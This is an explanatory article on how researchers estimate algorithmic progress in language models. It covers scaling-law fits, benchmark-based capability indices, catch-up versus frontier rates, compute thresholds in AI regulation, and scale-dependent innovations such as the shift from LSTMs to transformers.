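- E is the loss that no model can remove. The data were too noisy to estimate it well, so most versions of the fit set it to zero. Including it made little difference to the rate of progress.
- p and q set the size of the errors due to limited model size and limited data. They differ between the three text collections.
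- α and β determine how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow.
- Y is the model's publication date and Y0 is a reference year.
- u and v are the yearly rates at which better methods shrink the two errors when N and D stay the same.

A year of progress multiplies the size error by e^(−u). Making the model e^(u/α) times larger would have the same effect, so the effective number of parameters grows at a rate of u/α a year. In the same way, effective data grows at v/β. Since C ≈ 6ND, the compute needed for a given loss falls each year by a factor of

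e^(u/α + v/β)

The best estimates in the conference version of the paper are α = 0.083, β = 0.030, u = −0.001 and v = 0.038. The exponent is therefore about −0.01 + 1.27 = 1.26. The compute needed falls 3.5-fold a year, so it halves every 6.6 months. The paper's median halving time is 6.1 months, which differs because it comes from repeating the fit on many resampled versions of the data.

The evidence is weak for the split these numbers imply, in which all the progress came from using data better and none from using parameters better. In the resampled fits, u tends to be high when v is low, so the estimate of total progress is much more stable than the estimate of either part. Epoch AI reports that small changes in the fitting procedure sometimes shift most of the gain to parameters.

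### Why the interval widened

The abstract of the first version gave a halving time of about 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. In the conference version, the estimate is still about 8 months, but the interval is 2 to 22 months. The interval changed mostly because the two abstracts report different results.

Ho and colleagues fitted about 90 versions of the law. In some, better methods could improve only the use of parameters or only the use of data, and in some, α and β could differ between text collections. They compared the versions by repeatedly leaving out one language model, fitting each version to the rest and checking how well it predicted the missing one. Several versions did about equally well. The researchers chose one as their preferred law and also pooled the results from a larger group of versions.

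| Version of the paper | Fit | Halving time (months) | Interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, March 2024 | Preferred law | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| First, March 2024 | Ten best laws pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 |
| Conference | Preferred law | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Conference | Wider group of laws pooled | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 |

Ho and colleagues first put the preferred law's interval in the abstract and later replaced it with the pooled one. The preferred law's interval allows for noise in the data but assumes that the law has the right form. The pooled interval also allows for doubt about the form, so it better reflects the overall uncertainty. Epoch AI attributes the wider interval partly to updated data, but the table suggests that this had a smaller effect. Epoch AI also says that a bug later found in the code barely changed the results. Its 2024 summary of the research still gives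 5 to 14 months.

Halving times of 2 and 22 months mean that the compute needed falls by factors of 64 and 1.5 a year. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end of this range. They also measured more directly how much compute later models needed to match two particular language models, and found slower halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months.

### How much came from scale

Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement in perplexity to larger models and more training data, and 5 to 40% to better algorithms. They estimate that the share due to algorithms shrank over time, from about 44% of the gain between a simple recurrent network from 2012 and an LSTM from 2016 to about 7% of the gain between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. Their fit shows no slowdown in algorithmic progress after 2018, so the most likely explanation for the smaller share is that developers began to increase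 compute much faster.

Halving every 7.5 months amounts to a 22,000-fold reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score between 2014 and 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so algorithms contributed a little over 40% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. But no comparison in the data shows even a 10,000-fold reduction, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes much of the 22,000-fold figure to the growth of training runs.

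### When larger models also have better methods

A time term treats all developers as having equally good methods on a given date, but some have better methods than others. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) examines how this can bias the estimates. If the developers with the most compute in a given year also have the best methods, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to compute, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. The estimate is too high if developers with less compute have better methods.

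The size of the bias is easy to work out for the simple formula at the start of this section. Suppose efficiency really grows by g orders of magnitude a year and average compute by m. Suppose also that, within any one year, a model with ten times the compute has methods that are better by c orders of magnitude. The fit then gives a yearly rate of

(g − cm) / (1 + c)

Suppose algorithms truly improve threefold a year (g = 0.48) and training compute grows fourfold a year (m = 0.60). If, among models released at the same time, those with ten times the compute also use methods that are twice as good (c = 0.3), the estimated progress is only 1.7-fold a year, and if their methods are half as good (c = −0.3), it is 8.7-fold. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove this bias, because it comes from who trains which models.

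Either pattern is plausible. The richest companies can hire the best researchers, but a company with little compute has more reason to use it efficiently. An Epoch AI assessment by Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 paper, reports that, because of this problem, true progress could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Perplexity on old text collections reveals little about the abilities of current models, while most newer benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and others published in December 2025, combines 38 benchmarks into a longer record. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models and assumes that

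score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(M − B)))

M is the model's capability, B is the benchmark's difficulty, and s determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If its capability is one unit higher than the difficulty and s is 1, it scores 73%. A computer searches for the values of M, B and s that best reproduce all the scores at once. An early model and a recent one can be placed on the same scale even if they share no benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks used for each.

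Zero on the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with newer data and different units. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the index in September 2026, at 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164.

One number can't describe a model completely. For instance, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images. But for benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores, the fitted values explain about 81% of the variation on average.

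To get from capability to algorithmic progress, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that

M = k ln C + b

where b represents the quality of a model's algorithms and data. The first step is to estimate k from models that differ in compute but share a training recipe, so that b is the same for all of them. Only three families had enough data, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. Their average k is 0.168. The second step is to calculate b for the models that set capability records. It rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

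exp(0.297/0.168) = e^1.77 ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k, which enters the calculation twice. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. If the training compute of frontier models grew 4.5-fold a year, as the paper's figures roughly imply, extra compute accounted for 0.168 × ln 4.5 ≈ 0.25 units of that rise and better algorithms for the remaining 0.30. A smaller k would attribute less of the rise to compute and more to algorithms. It would also make each unit of improvement in b equivalent to a larger increase in compute.

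| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The range across the three families is therefore 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Ho and the other authors were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. When they used the models with the highest b at each date instead of those with the highest capability, the central estimate was ninefold a year. They also had to assume that k does not change as methods improve, because they had too little data to test this.

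### The cheapest model at each level

Researchers can also estimate progress without a scaling law by choosing a capability level and finding each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one. They then plot those models' compute on a logarithmic scale against release date and fit a line. The slope gives the rate at which the required compute fell.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this approach for models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose index averaged ten benchmarks at the time, and drew a separate line for every fifth point on the index. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median slope, halving every 2.9 months. An average in which Scher used judgement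 to give some score levels more weight showed a fall of nearly 60-fold a year, or a halving every 2 months.

For example, Scher estimates that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6×10^24 FLOP to train. A smaller model in the company's Qwen3 series, released seven and a half months later, did better on the benchmarks and took only 7.8×10^23 FLOP. That is an 11-fold saving, or about 47-fold a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it produced about seven times as many tokens on the benchmarks. The extra compute needed to run it therefore offset some of the saving in training compute.

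One critic objected that the result depended on a few inefficient models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 had a reputation for using enormous amounts of compute to make up for mediocre methods. If such a model is the first to reach a score, the trend line for that score starts too high, and the next competent model looks like a huge algorithmic advance. For example, Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 points, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with much less compute about a week later, which is too soon for algorithms to have improved that much.

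Scher replied by rerunning the analysis without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. Several levels that these models had never affected also had slopes of 16- to 26-fold a year. The critic accepted that the two models did not explain the result, but still thought it was too high, partly because newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at the benchmarks.

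The reply works for the median, but the weighted average still seems sensitive to extreme slopes. The slopes range from a 2-fold fall a year at one level to a 30,000-fold fall at the 45-point level. Leaving out the 45-point level would lower the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example from the same kind of analysis. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, a year.

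The lines for 5, 10, 15 and 20 points all start from GPT-4, the first model in the data to pass those levels, because weaker models from before 2023 lacked either a score or a compute estimate. A smaller model might have reached the lower levels earlier. Scher's overall estimate, which takes other evidence into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

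| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | Image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical fit | Models that set capability records | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | Models of similar capability | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
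| MIRI | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |

Much of the spread arises because some estimates measure catch-up progress and others measure frontier progress. The last two rows measure catch-up progress, which is how much less compute later models need to match an earlier model's results. The sixfold estimate is closer to frontier progress because it compares models that were the best of their time and uses k to calculate how much compute the older methods would have needed to match the newer models.

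Catch-up progress should be faster for several reasons. The first model to reach a level has often used more compute than necessary because its developers were trying to be first. Later developers know that the level can be reached and may know how others reached it. They can also use distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute.

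That is a 33-fold saving only for a developer who already has BERT. A developer without it would have to train both models, using 103% of the compute needed for BERT alone. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities but does not allow a company whose largest run was 10^25 FLOP to reach greater abilities with another run of that size. The first developer of AGI cannot save compute this way because there will be no earlier AGI to imitate.

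Distillation may not explain much of the gap between 6-fold and 16-fold, though. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its main estimate and gets similar results when it includes them. This test is weak, because companies often do not disclose whether they used distillation. The choice of method also affects the estimate, since the paper gets 6-fold from its statistical fit and 10-fold from direct comparison.

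Forecasters need the rate of frontier progress to predict when developers will first be able to train AGI. Of the published figures, the sixfold estimate has the most suitable definition, but it depends on a value of k from 12 Llama models that were far less capable than AGI.

The choice of algorithmic estimate greatly affects projections of effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on what might follow AGI, multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get about 11, which it rounds down to 10. It also mentions the sixfold estimate for algorithms, which would double the unrounded product to 22.5. Using Scher's 60-fold rate would raise it to 225. At these three unrounded rates, effective compute would grow by five orders of magnitude in 4.8, 3.7 and 2.1 years. The last figure would be a mistake because Scher's rate is for reproducing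 existing abilities, not creating new ones.

Other forecasts do depend on the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without more chips or human staff. Tadepalli's model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the compute needed to do them. For the second quantity, the relevant rate is how quickly the compute needed to run an AI model at a fixed level of performance falls, because that determines how many automated researchers a given stock of chips can support.

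Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency progress, one from running models and three from training them, into a central rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.5- to 7.5-fold. When Tadepalli simulated many combinations of the uncertain inputs, progress accelerated in 49% of them. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

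### Errors in estimates of training compute

AI companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model. Outsiders estimate it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run, and they often have to guess some of these figures. Errors in these estimates affect the estimated rate of progress only if they differ between models. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the error cancels when one divides an older model's compute by a newer one's.

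Random errors are especially harmful when a researcher picks the model that used the least compute at each level, because a model whose compute is badly underestimated will look like a record. Suppose a dozen equally efficient models come out over two years, and the estimates of their compute are wrong by up to a factor of three in either direction. The record could appear to fall ninefold, or threefold a year, without any progress. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200-fold a year, largely because of a few wrong entries for small models in Epoch AI's database. Scher corrected them, but less obvious errors could remain.

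Missing models can also distort the lines. OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level earlier and perhaps with less compute, but Scher had no reliable compute estimate for it. Including o1 might have made that line less steep.

Some estimates also leave out compute that contributed to the final model. They usually exclude the compute used to train any larger model that the developers distilled or used to write training text, so the smaller model appears more efficient than it was. Most estimates cover only pretraining. Scher thought post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for the great majority of models in the data, but Grok 4 was a clear exception. If developers use a growing share of compute for post-training, counting only pretraining will increasingly overstate progress.

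Outsiders could also overestimate the compute of newer models by more than that of older ones, which would lead them to underestimate algorithmic progress.

### Legal limits set in FLOP

Policy work in 2026 draws on the whole range of estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold a year, and *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, gives 3- to 60-fold. Barnett's sources include the 2024 language-model paper and Scher's analysis.

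The difference matters for rules that apply above a fixed amount of training compute. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify the general-purpose models subject to its strictest requirements. Suppose a government chose that threshold because a model trained with that much compute had a particular dangerous ability. The table shows how much compute the same ability would take three years later, and how often the government would have to divide its threshold by ten to keep covering models with that ability.

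| Yearly fall in compute | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | Time between tenfold cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3×10^24 | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 3.7×10^23 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6×10^22 | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 2.4×10^21 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 4.6×10^19 | 7 months |

If the compute needed fell threefold a year, a legislature could probably revise the threshold in time, but a 60-fold annual fall would require a regulator with the power to change it at short notice. There is also reason to doubt that the 60-fold rate could continue for three years, since the 4.6×10^19 FLOP in the last row is only about five times the compute used in Patel and Han's largest experiment.

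*The Closing Window* considers an international agreement that would ban training runs above a compute limit and require governments to monitor large groups of AI chips. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, a developer could eventually train one on a group of chips too small to monitor, even under a lower limit. Barnett argues that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough. The proposed agreement therefore also restricts research into more efficient training.

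Catch-up rates apply when someone has already trained the dangerous model. If the agreement prevents this, nobody can distil the model, and the fastest catch-up rates are probably too high. A government that adopts the limit early enough may therefore have more time than the 60-fold figure implies. If the model already exists and others can use it, they may be able to train a copy with far less compute than the original took. A law that counts only the compute used in the final training run would then not cover the copy, even if the combined compute for both models was well above the limit.

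## Savings that grow with the size of the training run

A claim that the compute needed falls threefold a year applies the same factor to training runs of every size. The statistical estimates assume this. In the scaling law of Ho and colleagues, better methods reduce the errors but don't change the exponents α and β, so a year of progress saves the same fraction of compute in a small run as in a large one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* similarly keeps the slope k fixed, but its appendix considers the case where better methods change it. The saving would then differ between capability levels, and developers with larger compute budgets could gain more capability from the same new methods.

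A single factor accurately describes how much a method cuts compute only if the old and new curves are parallel when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. A method that makes the curve steeper is a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that the factor by which it cuts compute grows with the size of the training run.

### Curves with different slopes

Suppose that a training run of C FLOP leaves an excess loss, L − E, of p/C^a with the old method and q/C^b with the new one. To find how much compute the old method needs to match a new run of size C, set the two losses equal and solve:

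C_old = (p/q)^(1/a) × C^(b/a)

Dividing by C gives the saving:

saving = (p/q)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If a and b are equal, the last exponent is zero and the saving is the same for every run. If b is larger than a, the saving grows with C. If b is smaller, the saving shrinks as C grows, and above some size the new method is worse than the old one.

Suppose that a is 0.05, b is 0.06, and the two methods do equally well at 10^16 FLOP. The saving is then (C/10^16)^0.2.

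| Compute with the new method (FLOP) | Compute the old method needs (FLOP) | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 10^16 | none |
| 10^18 | 2.5×10^18 | 2.5-fold |
| 10^21 | 10^22 | 10-fold |
| 10^26 | 10^28 | 100-fold |
| 10^31 | 10^34 | 1,000-fold |

A researcher who tests the new method at 10^16 FLOP will see no reason to adopt it, while a company whose runs take 10^26 FLOP would save 99% of its compute.

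If developers switch to the new method, invent nothing else, and make their largest run five times bigger every year, the saving over the old method grows by a factor of 5^0.2, or 1.38, a year. A forecaster who compares each year's largest model with the old method will record 38% algorithmic progress a year, although the algorithms have stopped changing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a similar example. If the advantage of transformers over the older LSTM design were ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale, scaling up alone would register as an extra tenfold algorithmic improvement over those seven years.

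### Reversing innovations one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested whether something like this happened. They wanted to know which innovations produced the 22,000-fold saving implied by Ho and colleagues' halving time. The paper came out in November 2025, and the figures below come from the later revised version.

The researchers began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a pretraining loss of 5.3.

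| Modern component | Older alternative | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer's main calculation | Normalization after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD optimizer | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09-fold |
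| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Two other common schedules | Less than 1.05-fold |

(An activation function is the simple non-linear step inside each layer.)

None of these changes halves the compute needed, and together they save less than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with the older activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. If the separate savings multiplied, the modern transformer would need 3.55 times less compute than the retro one, but it needed only 1.33 times less. Removing one part from a system designed around it exaggerates how much that part contributed. They compare the effect to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T.

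They also trained an LSTM, the leading design for language models before the transformer appeared in 2017. The modern transformer reached a loss of 5.3 with about 10^15 FLOP, and the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

Some innovations were too hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. These were about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Including them raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000.

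### LSTMs and transformers at larger scales

To see whether scale could explain the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters on the same collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, because a badly chosen rate could make one design look less efficient than it is. They then took the lowest loss each design reached at each amount of compute, subtracted an estimated minimum loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law.

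The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two transformer curves are nearly parallel, so the changes made to transformers after 2017 save about the same fraction of compute at every scale tested. The LSTM's curve is flatter. With these exponents, b/a − 1 is about 0.39, so the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the size of the transformer run. It rises from 7.9-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 29-fold at about 3×10^16 FLOP, and by extrapolation to 77-fold at the scale of 2017 models.

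The second scale-dependent innovation in the paper is Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 finding that model size and training data should grow in proportion. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others had recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as only C^0.27, where C is compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute a developer following the 2020 advice would waste if the 2022 scaling law is correct, but did not test this by experiment. By their formula, the correction cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3×10^22 FLOP and about 18 at 10^24 FLOP. They caution that it is unclear how many developers followed the earlier advice.

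They then extrapolated all the savings to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for the training compute of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Saving at 1.3×10^22 FLOP | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer trained on the 2020 advice | 352-fold | 72% |
| 2022 correction to model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All scale-independent changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

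(The last share comes from the retro-to-modern changes and mixture of experts. The total leaves out better data and tokenization because the estimates for them are so uncertain.)

### How much of the historical trend this explains

On a logarithmic scale, 3,360 is 81% of the way to 22,000, with a factor of 6.5 left over. The 81% slightly overstates how much of the trend the reconstruction explains, because the two gains cover different lengths of time. With a halving time of 8 months, Ho and colleagues' trend reaches 22,000 in about 9.6 years, while Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction reaches 3,360 over eleven years, from 2012 to 2023. The trend therefore grows 2.8-fold per year and the reconstruction 2.1-fold. Comparing these yearly rates on a logarithmic scale, the reconstruction explains about 71% of the trend.

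The total is also very sensitive to the scaling exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. It could therefore be far below Ho and colleagues' figure or above it. In all these variations, most of the reconstructed progress still came from two scale-dependent changes.

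The LSTM's slope is the weakest part of the evidence. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but published very little about scaling LSTMs, so better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper. The estimate also extrapolates the LSTM's curve much further than the transformer's. A 3,360-fold saving at 1.3×10^22 FLOP means an equally good LSTM would need about 4×10^25 FLOP, hundreds of millions of times the compute of the largest LSTM in the experiments.

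In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Anson Ho responded to these results and accepted much of the argument behind them. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs, yet progress of tenfold a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Ho finds it plausible that much of the measured gain came from scaling up a few innovations, and says that almost all existing estimates, including his own, were misleading about the source of the gain.

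Ho disputes how much of the trend the experiments can explain. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* explains that the first version of the paper, to which he was responding, extrapolated to the larger compute budgets of 2025. That version obtained a total of over 20,000-fold. The experiments ran from 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, with LSTMs below 10^17, and the extrapolation went to 10^23. Ho points out that scale-dependence could become stronger or weaker over that range. The result is also only 2.23-fold a year, while his best guess for recent progress is tenfold a year. He thinks the paper gives too little attention to better data and post-training, which could explain some of the difference.

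Ho's best counterexample is the year before he wrote, when models became considerably more capable without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent innovations give no extra benefit if the scale stays the same, so he thinks better data is the more likely cause. The explanation given by Gundlach and colleagues may therefore fit the 2010s better than the mid-2020s. This does not contradict their work, which covered pretraining up to 2023.

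It is also unclear how much the LSTM effect contributed to Ho and colleagues' original estimate. Their data include transformers of many sizes from several years. If later transformers had been no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the fit could in principle have detected this. But compute and publication date rose together, and the fit used the same exponents for LSTMs and transformers, so it was unlikely to distinguish a steeper curve from steady progress.

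### What happens to the compute requirement for AGI

F_AGI falls only when methods improve. In the example with two power laws, suppose that AGI takes 10^34 FLOP with the old method and 10^31 with the new one. F_AGI falls 1,000-fold in the year developers learn of the new method and then stays at 10^31. The saving measured at the frontier, however, keeps rising by 38% a year if the largest run is still growing. Larger runs do bring AGI closer, but a forecaster already counts them in the term for physical compute.

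Measuring at a fixed score avoids this error but introduces a different one. The new method cuts F_b tenfold, from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP, and the researcher correctly records no progress after that. But the method also cuts F_AGI 1,000-fold, so the ratio R = F_AGI/F_b drops from 10^12 to 10^10. The benchmark understates progress towards AGI by a factor of 100 because the method saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs.

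Measurements at small scale can also overstate how much compute a method would save in training AGI. Forethought cites research on data filtering which found that the benefit shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Nobody knows how large a training run AGI will take, so nobody can read the right saving off the curves, even if the curves continue as expected.

The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline algorithm as much as on the scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows about 63% a year, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A forecaster who uses the LSTM baseline could extrapolate the 63% growth for years even if developers discover nothing that improves on current models.

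Including the effects of compute growth in the software term distorts forecasts most when compute growth slows. Suppose that measured algorithmic progress is threefold a year while physical compute grows fivefold, and that scale-dependent savings account for half of this progress on a logarithmic scale. If growth in physical compute falls to 1.5-fold a year, a forecaster who leaves the software term unchanged will expect effective compute to grow 4.5-fold a year. But the scale-dependent half will shrink in proportion to compute growth on the same logarithmic scale, so effective compute will grow only about threefold a year. An increase of five orders of magnitude will then take 10.5 years instead of 7.7.

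### Progress at a fixed amount of compute

In Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms, James Tillman tries to remove the effect of larger training runs from the measured gains in efficiency. He uses the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, in which efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months (1.9-fold a year) instead of every 7 (3.5-fold a year).

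Both doubling times depend on counting from 2017. Ho's rate of 2.23-fold a year comes from spreading nearly the same total gain over about 12 years, which would make the doubling time at 10^18 FLOP about 20 months. The rate would also differ at another fixed amount of compute. As Tillman notes, even the 155-fold gain comes almost entirely from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which developers can do only once. The paper's 2.6-fold figure for all scale-independent changes works out to about 1.17-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. Patel and Han started with a transformer, held compute at 10^19 FLOP, and found a similarly slow rate of 1.24-fold a year for model design, though adding better data raised it to 1.9-fold.

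Tillman also argues that Gundlach and colleagues, who treat mixture of experts as a constant 2-fold saving, may have underestimated scale-dependence. Two estimates by other researchers put the saving at 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. They disagree about the size, but in both the saving grows with compute. If that is right, part of the 12% that the paper attributes to scale-independent changes should count as scale-dependent, like the other 88%.

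These results make legal limits on training compute look more effective. If a government caps the size of training runs, developers cannot achieve the part of measured progress that depends on larger runs, so capability under the cap grows more slowly than the historical rate suggests. Tillman concludes that governments would have less need to restrict algorithmic research as well. That conclusion depends on pretraining, however, and Ho's counterexample suggests that developers can still make progress below the cap by improving data or distilling an existing model.

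The opposite policy, letting training runs grow while holding back algorithms, looks harder. *AI 2040*, a proposal Tillman discusses, would let the largest runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. As runs grow, the advantage of a scale-dependent method becomes easier to notice. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM 100-fold at current scale, and Tillman doubts anyone could prevent its discovery for long.

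### Comparing methods at last year's scale

AI companies can measure progress without going back to LSTMs, because they know how their own methods from a year ago scaled. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes two ways to do this. In its example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains its best model of 2025 on 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a new model with better methods on 3×10^25 FLOP.

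In the first calculation, the company asks how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match the 2026 model. Its scaling curve for the 2025 methods gives 10^26 FLOP, so the saving is

10^26 / (3×10^25) ≈ 3.3

or about 3-fold. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies come from calculations of this kind.

In the second, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP, the scale of the year before. The 2025 methods would need 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, so the saving is

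(2.5×10^25) / 10^25 = 2.5

The difference matters because, if AI systems took over AI research while the stock of chips stayed roughly constant, they could speed up their work only through savings that don't require larger training runs. Davidson thinks the difference is small because companies probably compare methods every few months, and compute does not grow much in that time.

A long interval would cause a larger error. Davidson gives another invented example, in which mixture of experts gives a 1.1-fold saving at 10^20 FLOP and a 4-fold saving at 10^25 FLOP. A forecaster who measured the saving only after years of scaling up would credit the idea with the full 4-fold saving, although most of it came from the extra compute.

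A small correction matters more the closer research is to the point at which it speeds itself up. Many models of this process use a number r, which Davidson estimates as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. On a logarithmic scale, replacing 3.3-fold with 2.5-fold lowers r by about 24%, so an r of 1.2 would become 0.9. According to Epoch AI, published estimates of r are very uncertain and lie on both sides of 1. Even a correction of the size in Davidson's example could change the prediction. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data needed to calculate it.

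### Whether automated researchers could find such methods

Ho expects limited compute to slow automated research more than Davidson expects it to. Existing models of self-accelerating research include researchers' work and sometimes the compute for experiments, but Ho knows of none that includes larger training runs as a separate source of software progress. The models may therefore attribute gains from scaling up to research. He also thinks they use too low a figure for past progress, so they understate the chance of acceleration. Considering both errors, he leans against expecting an explosion in software progress, but he would still give about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of progress in a single year.

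*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that researchers with limited compute may test and discard an innovation that helps only in large training runs. Josephson's team tested several innovations on a model with 165 million parameters. Three that help at any scale together reduced the compute needed about 3.5-fold. According to the team's review of earlier research, the transformer reduces it 10- to 50-fold at large scale. Multi-query attention, which reduces memory use, seemed unimportant in the small models of 2019 but became valuable as models grew.

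Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though there are fewer frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that the experiments considered small have grown. An experiment on hundreds of advanced chips is now small for a leading company, but large enough to show which methods improve with scale.

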